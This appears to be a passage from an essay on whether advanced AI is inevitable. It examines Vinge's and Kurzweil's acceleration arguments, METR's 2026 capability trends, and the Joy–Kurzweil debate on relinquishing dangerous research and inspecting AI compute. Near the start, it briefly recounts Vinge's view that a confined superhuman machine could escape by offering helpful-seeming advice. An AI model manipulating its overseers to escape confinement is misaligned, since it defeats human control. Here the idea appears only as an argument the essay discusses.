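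### Vinge's stronger claim

Vinge did not think the built-in laws would work. In his 1993 essay, he argued that rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less capable, so competition would favour the more dangerous models without them. He also doubted that confinement would work, because a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would have ample time to devise helpful advice that would also set it free. If Vinge is right about the rules, the competition that Moravec expects to produce the machines would also undo his plans for governing them.

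Vinge made a stronger claim about the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence than Moravec had in 1978. He wrote that he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030, and that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". The word "can" allows for technical doubts: Penrose might be right about thinking, or the neuron might be far more powerful than it seems, in which case the Singularity would never happen. But Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government in the world understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it ensures that someone else gets it first.

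Vinge's argument at least addresses the case that Moravec dismissed. But Vinge doesn't say who the "someone else" would be if every government had forbidden the work. It could be a government that signs the ban and cheats, or a private group that no government finds. Either would need money, equipment and enough secrecy to finish. He also moves from the claim that all governments are afraid to the claim that they would fail to act together. That step needs its own argument, because frightened governments sometimes race each other and sometimes negotiate. Vinge could reply that he counted four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI itself, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. A ban on AI laboratories would leave the other three open, and he thought that work on the links between people and computers was advancing almost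 unnoticed, as ordinary engineering.

Vinge called the Singularity an "inevitable consequence" of human competitiveness and of what technology makes possible, but he added that "we are the initiators". He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can set off however large it is, and argued that people are free to arrange the starting conditions to make the outcome less hostile. Moravec thought voters would have most of a century to write and revise their laws, but Vinge thought people could influence the Singularity only before it began, and he admitted that it might not be clear which way to push.

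## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec and Vinge expected advanced machine intelligence because anyone who stops developing it will fall behind competitors. Kurzweil agrees about competition, but he puts more weight on a pattern that he believes runs through the whole history of technology and of life before it. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay on his forecasts, presents this pattern as a supposed proof that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable". A trend can support that conclusion only if it would continue whatever people decided, so the argument depends largely on what keeps the trend going.

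The pattern is exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, illustrates it with a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner sees that they cover less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, they have covered the lake and killed his fish. Kurzweil thinks most forecasters make the owner's mistake. They extend a straight line because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight.

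### The law step by step

The fullest statement comes from Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process yields better methods, and those methods help to create the next stage. Engineers design new computers on existing ones, for example.
2. The returns of the process, such as its speed or cost-effectiveness, therefore grow exponentially.
3. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people devote more resources to improving it, so the rate of exponential growth itself grows.
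4. Any particular method, which Kurzweil calls a paradigm, eventually exhausts its potential. A new paradigm then replaces it, and exponential growth continues.

Kurzweil applies this to biology as well as to engineering. Primitive cells took billions of years to evolve, the main animal body plans tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands. Early people needed tens of thousands of years to develop sharp edges, fire and the wheel, while the World Wide Web became ubiquitous in under a decade. Kurzweil regards technology as a faster continuation of evolution. The continuity is looser than he suggests, because the third step, increasing the budget when results are good, has no counterpart in natural selection.

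The main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy after adjusting for inflation. The machines progress from electromechanical calculators to those built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and finally integrated circuits, which are chips that hold many transistors. Gordon Moore, one of the inventors of the integrated circuit, observed in the mid-1970s that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling every two years. This is Moore's law, and for Kurzweil it describes only the fifth of these five paradigms. He expected Moore's law to expire by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

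Kurzweil drew the chart on a logarithmic scale, where each step up is a tenfold increase and exponential growth makes a straight line. To his surprise, the line curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. He also found exponential growth in DNA sequencing, internet connections and magnetic storage. Magnetic storage is useful evidence because its progress does not depend mainly on shrinking transistors.

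### The equations

Kurzweil gives a simple mathematical model. Let *V* be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that people add to their knowledge at a rate proportional to the power of the computers they have:

*V* = C₁*W*

d*W*/d*t* = C₂*V*

Combining the two gives d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, where *k* is C₁ times C₂, and the solution is

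*W* = *W*₀ e^(*kt*)

This works like compound interest. The more knowledge people have, the faster they add to it, and it doubles in a fixed period.

A fixed period does not match the chart, where the doubling times shrink. Kurzweil therefore adds spending on computing, *N*, and assumes that it grows exponentially as well, at a rate *g*:

*N* = *N*₀ e^(*gt*)

d*W*/d*t* = C₂*NV* = *kN*₀ e^(*gt*) *W*

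Now the growth rate of knowledge rises along with spending, and the solution is

*W* = *W*₀ exp[(*kN*₀/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1)]

This is a double exponential, a curve whose exponent is itself growing exponentially. (Kurzweil's printed solution contains a slip. It has *t* squared in the exponent, which grows much more slowly than his own equation requires.) The formula he fits to the historical machines does have the right form:

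calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

This comes to one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. Over the century, the doubling time falls from about four years to a little over one.

Kurzweil's later figures can be used to test his formula, which implies that a dollar should have bought about 220,000 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, he reports an increase of about 11,200 times, a twentieth of that. No ordinary industry comes close to this rate, but it amounts to a doubling every sixteen months, whereas the formula implies that the doubling time should have fallen to eleven. He now describes the long-term trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means exponential growth at a steady rate rather than the rising rate he had predicted.

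Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second, based on 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second in each connection. Like Moravec, he argues that errors in such an estimate hardly matter. If the brain is a thousand times more powerful than he thinks, computers will match it only nine years later, and if it is a billion times more powerful, 24 years later. These delays are short because he assumes that doubling times keep shrinking. If the doubling time stayed at sixteen months, the delays would be 13 and 40 years.

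### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also applies the law to technology as a whole. He holds that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the 21st century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, the first hundred of them within 25 calendar years. If the rate doubles smoothly, the progress made in the first *T* years is

∫₀ᵀ 2^(*t*/10) d*t* = (10/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1)

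For a century, this gives 14.43 × 1,023, or about 14,800 years of progress. It equals 100 when *T* is about 30, so the first hundred years of progress would take about 30 calendar years.

Both of Kurzweil's figures follow if progress runs throughout each decade at the speed it should reach only at the decade's end. The first decade counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40, and half of the third as another 40, for a total of 100 years of progress in exactly 25 years. All ten decades together give 20,460 years of progress. The same shortcut reproduces his 2005 estimate that the twentieth century contained about 20 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Assuming continuous growth instead gives 14. Kurzweil also says that the acceleration is accelerating. If the doubling time shrank steadily from ten years to about nine by 2100, the century's total would reach 20,000, but the first 100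 years of progress would still take more than 29 years.

The gap between 14,800 and 20,000 matters less than the unclear meaning of "a year of progress". *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), takes progress to mean growth in knowledge, understanding or well-being. If progress in this sense doubles every decade, then the years from 1992 to 2002 brought as much of it as all of human history before 1992, including farming, writing, vaccines and electricity, which few people would accept. Kurzweil could define progress more narrowly, perhaps as computing power, but then we could infer little from the 20,000 years about how much else will change.

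The claim can be tested against productivity growth. A commentator in TCS Daily (2005) reasoned that if innovation drives productivity and the rate of innovation doubles every decade, productivity growth should double too. It was 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005, so it should have reached 7 percent in the next decade and 14 percent in the one after. American productivity growth stayed below 3 percent in both. Kurzweil had argued in 2001 that official statistics understate growth by at least one percentage point a year because they miss improvements in quality, but a correction of about that size would still leave most of the gap.

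Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the next twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the steps after that shrink more slowly, and the next two would take about four and a half years and three and a half. A well-known criticism of these numbers wrongly assumes that the steps keep halving. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, Bess continues the halving for fifteen rounds and arrives at a century's worth of change in a single working day, which he calls absurd.

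### From a trend to a law

A curve through past data describes what happened. To call it a law, Kurzweil needs reason to think that the trend will continue and that he would have noticed if it had not held.

Many readers have doubted Kurzweil's choice of examples. A blogger in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) accepted the trends in hardware and software and expected truly intelligent machines, but objected to a chart on which major inventions arrive ever faster. Such a pattern can easily appear by accident, because people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. A list of milestones compiled at any date will therefore tend to crowd towards that date. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier complained, in The Kurzweil Library's *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, that Kurzweil groups different things into one category and draws a curve through them. Moore's law, for instance,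 becomes one phase in a series that starts with mechanical calculators. Lanier's complaint is weaker for the chart of 49 machines than for the chart of inventions, since calculations per dollar mean much the same thing in any decade.

In an online discussion, *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, one participant asked for examples of technologies that had not followed the law, and another named transport, where decades of rapid progress gave way to decades of stagnation. Airliners in 2026 fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Kurzweil has replied that communication now does much of what travel used to do. That may explain why people stopped demanding faster aircraft, but it implies that a technology can stop improving when people no longer want to pay for it. In 2001 Kurzweil said that the law covered "all of technology". By 2024 he was stating it for information technologies, a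 version that the evidence supports much better.

Most exponential growth ends. Rabbits that reach a new continent multiply until they run short of food, and Bess gives the example of a nuclear explosion, which blows apart the material that feeds it. Growth usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Kurzweil accepts this for any single paradigm but argues that a succession of S-curves can add up to a continuing exponential. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer keep a vacuum inside them, but by then transistors had already found a market in portable radios. Kurzweil expects computing to reach the physical limits of matter and energy eventually, but not in this century.

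The law depends heavily on its fourth step, that a new paradigm will be ready whenever an old one reaches its limits. Computing has changed paradigms four times, and each replacement arrived in time. These four successes are reasonable evidence for the step, but they cannot show that a fifth is certain, particularly since we would not be discussing computers as an example of endless growth if one of the four had failed.

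The philosopher Karl Popper set out a more general objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know in future, because anyone who could would know it already. So nobody can predict the future course of history. Kurzweil can answer that he predicts how much computing a dollar will buy and leaves open which inventions will make this possible. An insurer can likewise estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. This answer works for price and speed, but a machine that thinks also needs the right software, and predicting that somebody will find it means predicting a particular piece of knowledge.

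Kurzweil's forecasts of particular inventions have been less reliable than his curves. He called it "obvious" that three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, would come after Moore's law. The main AI processors of 2026 are still silicon chips, though manufacturers stack memory in layers. He thought the most promising route to the software was to scan the brain, with the help of robots the size of blood cells, and copy its design. AI companies instead trained large neural networks on text. Kurzweil deserves some credit here, because he wrote in 2001 that computers would one day read all the world's literature.

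### Moore's law as a plan

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil quotes a simpler explanation of Moore's law from Randy Isaac, IBM's head of basic science, who called it "a set of industry expectations and goals". Chipmakers published a shared roadmap of what they expected to achieve and when. Companies that made lenses or chemicals for chip factories could see from it what their customers would need in five years, and every chip designer assumed that rivals would keep to the schedule, so the roadmap's predictions also served partly as instructions.

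Kurzweil replies that computing was improving exponentially decades before Moore, when nobody had a roadmap, and that other information technologies have improved exponentially without one. This shows that exponential growth does not require a shared target. But the target may well have helped to keep the pace so regular from the 1970s onwards, and the trend looks like a law of nature because it is so regular.

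The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If the industry had kept its research staff at the size of the early 1970s, and each researcher had become less productive to the same degree, a doubling that took two years would have come to take about 36. (A smaller staff would have used up the easy ideas more slowly, so the true figure would be lower.)

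This finding undermines an assumption in Kurzweil's equations. He supposes that each improvement makes the next one easier in full proportion. Suppose instead that it helps less than proportionally:

d*W*/d*t* = *aNW*^φ, with φ less than 1

If φ is one half and spending is constant, knowledge grows in proportion to *t* squared, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. If spending grows exponentially at the rate *g*, knowledge settles into exponential growth at the rate *g*/(1 − φ), which here is 2*g*. This growth would appear as a straight line on a logarithmic chart, like the one in Kurzweil's 2024 book. In this version, the exponential growth in knowledge comes entirely from the growth in spending.

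### Who decides to spend

The variable *N* stands for people's decisions. It grows when directors approve new factories, governments award research grants and customers buy new computers. Kurzweil assumes that *N* grows exponentially, but his equations do not explain why. If people held spending constant, his model would give ordinary exponential growth instead of a double exponential. If they stopped spending, *N* would be zero, so d*W*/d*t* would be zero and computers would stop improving.

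The date of 2045 also depends on people deciding to spend money on computing. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of his reasoning, Kurzweil multiplied the computing power that $1,000 would buy by the amount the world would spend on computing each year. He expected one computer to match one brain much earlier. Annual spending was over $100 billion in 2005, and he expected it to rise. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, an essay on his forecasts, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, roughly the capacity he assigned to all human brains together, and each year's new machines to add a billion times as much. That total would require the world to spend about a trillion dollars a year.

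Kurzweil replies that success attracts investment. The computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to more than a trillion dollars in annual revenue by 2005, and its research budgets grew with it, because computers had proved so useful. Similarly, as progress within an aging paradigm slows, pressure builds to replace it. Kurzweil (2020), in *Celebrating*, an anniversary collection of his essays, points out that "research dollars are invested" in the next paradigm years before anyone needs it. Nobody has to plan the whole process, because each investor acts on the profit they think is likely.

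This is a convincing account of markets. It explains why spending on computing has grown through recessions and wars, and why no single investor's refusal would make much difference. But the explanation depends on incentives, as Kurzweil acknowledges when he writes that the "economic imperative of a competitive marketplace" fuels the law. His case therefore rests, like Moravec's, on competition among people who are free to build. It shows what to expect by default, when each developer follows its own incentives and there is no collective decision. To show that advanced machine intelligence is inevitable, he would also have to show that the returns would keep attracting enough money if governments taxed, restricted or banned the work. Kurzweil argues that attempts to give up such research would fail, but he cannot derive that from the curves.

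Kurzweil does have an advantage over a critic who thinks cutting the funding would be enough. Moravec's history of AI budgets suggested that hardware would keep getting cheaper even if AI research halted, which would help anyone who wanted to break the rule. The objection from decisions is therefore weaker against the claim that the trend would be hard to stop than against the claim that it continues by itself.

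### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has long kept to the same two dates, 2029 and 2045, and he repeated both in the 2024 book. He first predicted in 1999 that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and he has a $20,000 bet on it with Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. They agreed on rules that Kurzweil thinks make the test much harder than other versions. For 2045, he used to predict that people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, and he now says "many millions-fold".

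Kurzweil rates his predictions for earlier dates as more accurate than outside assessors do. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his own predictions for 2009 and judged 86 percent of them correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to assess Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, and reported in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) that they judged fewer than half to be true. In a later assessment of the predictions for 2019, Armstrong's volunteers judged only about a quarter to be true. These results fit the conclusion of *Halfway to the Singularity* that Kurzweil is good at predicting the direction of change but becomes less accurate the further ahead he looks, since few trends keep the same strength for twenty years.

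The 2001 essay shows that Kurzweil tends to be better at predicting what computers can do than at predicting outcomes that depend on whether people want a product or how banks behave. He expected supercomputers to reach his figure for the brain by 2010, and they reached it two or three years late. He expected computers to learn to read and use written documents during the 2010s, which was roughly right. But he was wrong that by 2010 glasses and contact lenses would project images onto people's retinas and computers would disappear as separate objects. He also wrote that recessions were likely to be "shallow and short lived", but the worst since the 1930s began less than seven years later.

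Kurzweil's forecast of human-level machine intelligence by 2029 is in his stronger subject. A 2018 survey found that AI experts did not expect it until around 2060. Kurzweil notes that by May 2022 the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029. It later moved even earlier.

### AI progress in 2026

The most useful measure of recent progress comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It estimates each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

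After that the pace quickened. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and revised its estimates. *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), a commentary on the revision, estimated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a large share of their computing on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a forecaster at METR described predictions for the whole year, made in mid-January, that looked much too conservative by February.

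These figures deserve some of the same caution as the 49 machines, because they also depend on what the measurers chose to include. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. For that version, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind the original trend had mostly taken people eight hours or less, so METR had to add longer ones as the models improved. The tasks are also largely software work, and a model that can program for hours may still be unable to do other kinds of work, such as running a kitchen.

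The price of a given level of AI performance has also fallen faster than cheaper computing can explain. Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling in computing power per dollar would cut costs only about 1.7-fold a year, so the rest of the decline must come largely from better methods. This supports his idea that information technologies improve in several ways at once, and that the effects of these improvements multiply.

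Spending on AI has grown much as Kurzweil assumes in his equations. He reports in the 2024 book that companies worldwide invested $189 billion in it in 2022, thirteen times as much as a decade earlier. But the forecast of a slowdown in METR's horizons illustrates how much the pace of progress depends on budgets. While a new training method uses a hundredth of a company's computing, the company can increase its spending on the method tenfold within its existing budget. Once the method uses half, a tenfold increase requires somebody to approve a larger total, and steady growth in past spending doesn't guarantee that they will.

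Events in 2025 and 2026 have mostly supported Kurzweil's forecasts. His date of 2029 seemed wildly optimistic to most experts when he published it, and it now looks reasonable or even late. The evidence for his 2045 forecast is much weaker, because it also requires direct links between brains and computers, and progress on those does not follow from AI's growing skill at mathematics or programming.

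### Why a correct forecast does not show inevitability

If a machine does pass the test in 2029, Kurzweil will have shown remarkable foresight, but the event might still have been avoidable. The Human Genome Project, one of his favourite examples, shows why. When it began in 1990, critics pointed out that reading all human DNA would take thousands of years at the speed of the time. Sequencing became exponentially faster, and the project finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, so those who had trusted the exponential trend were right. But the project also needed governments, chiefly the American one, to keep paying for it. If Congress had cancelled the funding in 1993, the same forecast would have failed because of a political decision, without contradicting any law of technology.

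In the same way, Kurzweil may have estimated the overall probability of arrival well because he correctly judged that companies and governments would keep investing. We would learn little from his success about what a serious attempt to stop would achieve, because nobody would have made one. For that, we have to look at cases where people did try to hold a technology back.

Forecasts can also help to bring about what they predict, as the chipmakers' roadmap did. Many people who went on to found, fund or work for technology companies bought Kurzweil's books, and he has worked on AI at Google. If Kapor loses the bet in 2029, some of the engineers whose work decided it will have read Kurzweil's prediction.

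## Kurzweil and Bill Joy on giving up dangerous research

Kurzweil's curves show what happens when nobody seriously tries to stop technological development. In April 2000, Bill Joy called for "relinquishment" in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, an essay for Wired, meaning that people should deliberately give up research or development that is too dangerous (Joy, 2000). He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology, because he was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, and the programs he wrote as a student had grown into the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system.

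Kurzweil started Joy worrying when they met in a hotel bar at a conference in the autumn of 1998. He gave Joy part of the unpublished *Age of Spiritual Machines*. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but he now took them seriously because he respected Kurzweil. After reading the pages, he was sure that Kurzweil was understating the danger.

### Joy's case for relinquishment

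Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Unlike bombs, the products of these technologies might copy themselves. In an example Joy took from the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler, tiny self-copying machines spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. Joy also expected the technologies to be within reach of small groups, because using them would take knowledge but no large facilities. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, takes rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually taken large programmes.

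Joy's worry about robots came partly from Moravec, who had written that in a completely free market superior robots would squeeze people out of existence, much as mammals from North America wiped out most of South America's marsupials. It came more from a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, that Kurzweil's book quotes. The passage describes people handing one decision after another to machines because the machines decide better, until society becomes so complicated that switching them off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but still saw some merit in the reasoning. Each step it describes is voluntary and sensible, like buying the ever-better housecleaning robots that Moravec described to Platt.

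Joy proposed relinquishment after rejecting the alternatives. Emigrating to space would leave most people behind. Drexler had suggested protecting the natural world with an immune system of defensive nanomachines, but Joy feared it would attack what it was supposed to protect. That left limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", though he was vague about which kinds. He thought rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing, so he plainly didn't want to end genetic engineering, but he didn't list the experiments he would forbid. Kurzweil took him to mean giving up whole fields, and much of their disagreement depends on that reading.

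Joy cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, alone and without conditions, as evidence that relinquishment can work. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so the American programme might have ended up arming terrorists and hostile states. International treaties against biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993) followed. The case is evidence against Moravec's view that a country which stops alone soon falls to its rivals, especially since the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly continued its programme. But it is limited evidence, because a country with nuclear weapons can manage without biological ones, and no company was getting rich from them.

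Joy uses the history of nuclear weapons as a warning. American scientists built the bomb because they feared Hitler would get one first, but they carried on after Germany surrendered, mostly, Joy thinks, because of momentum. In 1946 the United States proposed that governments hand their nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Joy calls this a lost opportunity, but he also quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who thought Stalin's government would almost certainly have refused the plan anyway.

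Joy admitted that checking compliance would be harder than it was in 1945, when inspectors could measure radioactivity and atomic tests were hard to hide. The new technologies belonged mostly to private companies, and inspectors would have to look inside laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also wanted scientists to adopt something like the Hippocratic oath and to blow the whistle when necessary, even at high personal cost.

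### Why Kurzweil refused

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that October. He was politer than some. The philosopher Max More had complained in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that Joy was ignorant of earlier thinking on the subject. Kurzweil agreed that the dangers were real, and according to Joy he gave humanity only "a better than even chance of making it through". He often defended Joy against people who found the dangers far-fetched. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil answered that this was about right at the current rate of progress, and that acceleration would compress it into 25. (The 25 years are up, and nobody has built one.)

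Kurzweil rejected Joy's remedy of giving up the research. He argued that nanotechnology is the result of engineers in every industry making things smaller, so there is no single project to cancel. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), which he prepared for a committee of Congress, he estimated that devices were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, or about 176 in volume, through hundreds of small steps, each of them harmless. If so, a ban would be hard to write and expensive to enforce, but not impossible, since governments set speed limits for millions of drivers who have no common project. The trend towards smaller parts also won't produce parts that copy themselves unless somebody designs them to.

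The political theorist Langdon Winner testified at the same hearing and took the other side, although Dafoe counts him among the writers who described technology as a force with a will of its own. Winner told the members that technological change is "never foreordained", and that people who call it inevitable discourage everyone else from taking part in the decision (House Committee on Science, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, 2003). A new technology needs a broad coalition willing to accept it, and American nuclear power had lost its coalition by the 1980s. This is a good answer where the public can refuse to buy the product or live next to it, but it helps less with something that an army or a laboratory could use without asking anyone.

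Kurzweil also argued that benefits and dangers come from the same knowledge. He quoted an unnamed "observer", again Kaczynski, who wrote that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad, because modern medicine depends on chemistry, physics, computer science and a rich economy. Kaczynski concluded that people should give up all technology and Kurzweil that they should give up very little, so their shared premise can't settle how much to give up. They disagree about how much weight to give the benefits and the dangers. Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research into their treatment had to end. He was arguing that stopping the research would be harmful, and perhaps wrong, but he assumed that somebody could stop it.

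The same knowledge can also be used for defence. Kurzweil's test case was the computer virus, which he thought did less than a thousandth as much harm as computers and networks did good. Programmers had kept viruses under control by responding to each new one as it appeared, which they could do because the knowledge was widely available. But people can learn from attacks only if they survive the early ones, and Joy feared machines that might destroy everything the first time they escaped. Kurzweil expected a far more vigorous response to a lethal threat, and he is probably right, but it may still come too late.

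### Ruin, secrecy and the end of capitalism

Kurzweil wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He had felt this pressure at one of his own companies, which sold speech recognition software. Each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last. He recalled that the previous version sold for perhaps a quarter of the price of the newest, and that he couldn't even give away the one before it. The three surviving competitors stayed very close in quality, and at least one firm that fell behind went out of business.

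This is good evidence that a company which stops alone will fail. But the laggards lost customers because a rival had a better product. If a law had kept every firm from adding a given feature, no firm would have lost customers for lacking it. Like Moravec's premise about the United States and the Soviet Union, the argument shows only that stopping alone is a disadvantage.

Kurzweil then argued that if governments forbid a broad field, research moves underground, beyond the reach of ethics and regulation, and terrorists gain "a monopoly on deadly expertise". If he is right, a ban would make the danger worse, which is a reason not to want one. The fact that research would continue underground is also some reason to doubt that a ban would work. But he assumes that hidden research would continue "unimpeded". People in hiding can't publish, recruit openly or order unusual equipment without attracting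 attention, and hardly anyone will invest in them. Most would work more slowly, and in some fields they couldn't work at all.

Joy and Kurzweil agreed that small groups would be able to build terrible things with knowledge alone. Joy wanted relinquishment for that reason, but Kurzweil objected that a ban would be hard to enforce, and it is hardest to enforce under those same conditions. If a technology needed conspicuous factories, Joy would have less to fear from small groups, and Kurzweil's objection would be weaker.

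Kurzweil's last reason is that a successful halt would require extreme political change. In 2001 he wrote that to stop the progress towards intelligent machines people would have to "repeal capitalism and every visage of economic competition". In prepared testimony two years later, he said that giving up nanotechnology would require a "Brave New World totalitarian scenario", a reference to Aldous Huxley's novel, in which a world government suppresses science to keep society stable. Both remarks concede that a halt is possible but object to what it would require. Kurzweil could fairly reply that a totalitarian world state isn't a realistic option, but he would then need to show that no milder measure would work. Capitalist countries forbid many profitable trades, such as the sale of kidneys, and remain capitalist. He argued that giving up nanotechnology means giving up nearly all technology.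 That may be true of a ban on making things small, but it isn't true of a ban on making things that copy themselves.

Kurzweil wanted the police to use computers to watch for dangerous uses of the new technologies, and noted that intelligence agencies already scanned telephone calls for key words. He and Joy both accepted some loss of privacy but differed over how much.

### Fine-grained relinquishment

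Kurzweil thought any responsible answer to the dangers should include relinquishment "at the right level". He said that he and Joy differed over "granularity", or how large an area of research to forbid. Broad relinquishment would mean giving up all of nanotechnology, for example, while fine-grained relinquishment would mean giving up a particular dangerous design and continuing with the rest of the field.

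His main example came from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded. It wanted nanotechnologists to agree not to build physical machines that can replicate in a natural environment. They could still build machines that needed materials not found in nature to copy themselves, because these couldn't replicate if they escaped. The nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle proposed a further safeguard, the "broadcast architecture". Each machine must fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server and can't pass them on to its copies, so whoever runs the server can halt the copying.

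Kurzweil acknowledged that an attacker could defeat this safeguard by altering the machine so that it keeps its instructions. Designers could give the machine too little memory to hold them all, but the attacker could add more. Designers could also encrypt the instructions and make them expire, but people had already stripped similar protection from music files. He concluded that such rules would probably prevent accidents, but that people would have to keep their defences a step ahead of a determined opponent.

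Kurzweil concedes quite a lot by accepting these limits. A machine that can replicate anywhere may be cheaper than one that needs special materials, and somebody making weapons would certainly prefer it. If people can decline to build it anyway, then they don't build everything that is feasible and useful to someone, and they can steer development at least that far. But he doesn't concede that anyone can prevent advanced machine intelligence. A narrow rule is easy to accept because researchers can still make nearly everything they wanted to make. Whether a similar rule for AI would be as easy to accept depends on whether developers could get most of the benefits without building the dangerous kind of system. The law of accelerating returns doesn't settle that question, because it concerns price and speed.

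Joy seems to have seen the disagreement in much the same way. In his endorsement of Kurzweil's 2005 book, printed in Penguin Random House's *Praise for The Singularity Is Near*, he says that their views differ "on the balance of promise and peril" and welcomes the book as a call for more dialogue.

### Developers who ignore the rules

Careless or malicious developers might ignore narrow limits too. Terrorists who would defy a ban on nanotechnology are unlikely to respect a guideline about replication. Kurzweil could answer that a narrow rule keeps responsible researchers at work, so lawbreakers would not be the only experts and would face well-informed opponents. That is an advantage over a broad ban, but a narrow rule also leaves the knowledge and equipment in many hands, and the forbidden machine may be one small change away from a legal one, as with the extra memory. Governments would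 find a broad ban harder to agree on, but anyone who broke it would have much more work to do to build the forbidden machine.

Carelessness is the easier problem. A careless company will usually follow a rule that costs it little, especially if its insurers insist. How much the remaining violators matter depends on what one of them can do. If a single escaped machine could ruin the planet, the number of groups able to build one becomes critical. Suppose that *N* groups could, and that each has the same small chance *q* of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does is

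P(no violation) = (1 − *q*)ᴺ

If *q* is one in a thousand, the chance of a safe year is 99.5 percent with five capable groups and 37 percent with a thousand.

### From nanotechnology to frontier AI

Unlike the nanotechnology of 2000, the most advanced AI of 2026 comes from only a few firms, which train their models on huge numbers of specialised chips at sites that are hard to hide. Joy wrote that ideas, unlike uranium, need no mining or refining and that people can copy them freely. Training an advanced AI model is more like refining uranium, but anyone who steals the finished model can copy it like an idea.

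Several of Kurzweil's reasons are therefore weaker for frontier AI. There is still no single project to stop, but there are a few large ones. Terrorists could not secretly assemble a site of that size. A rival government might, or it might build one openly and refuse to join any agreement, so the worry that the technology will fall into worse hands becomes mainly a worry about other states. Inspectors could watch the largest sites and the chip factories instead of everybody, which makes the task more like nuclear inspection than like Huxley's world government.

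That advantage may not last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a certain dangerous system takes 100,000 chips to train today, and that better chips and methods cut the requirement to a third every year. After *n* years,

chips needed = 100,000 / 3ⁿ

which comes to about 137 after six years and 5 after nine. By then inspectors would have to search offices and garages, and Kurzweil's warnings about underground research and universal surveillance would apply to AI rather well. Governments could slow the fall by also restricting research on chips and training methods, but that would be relinquishment on the broad scale he objected to.

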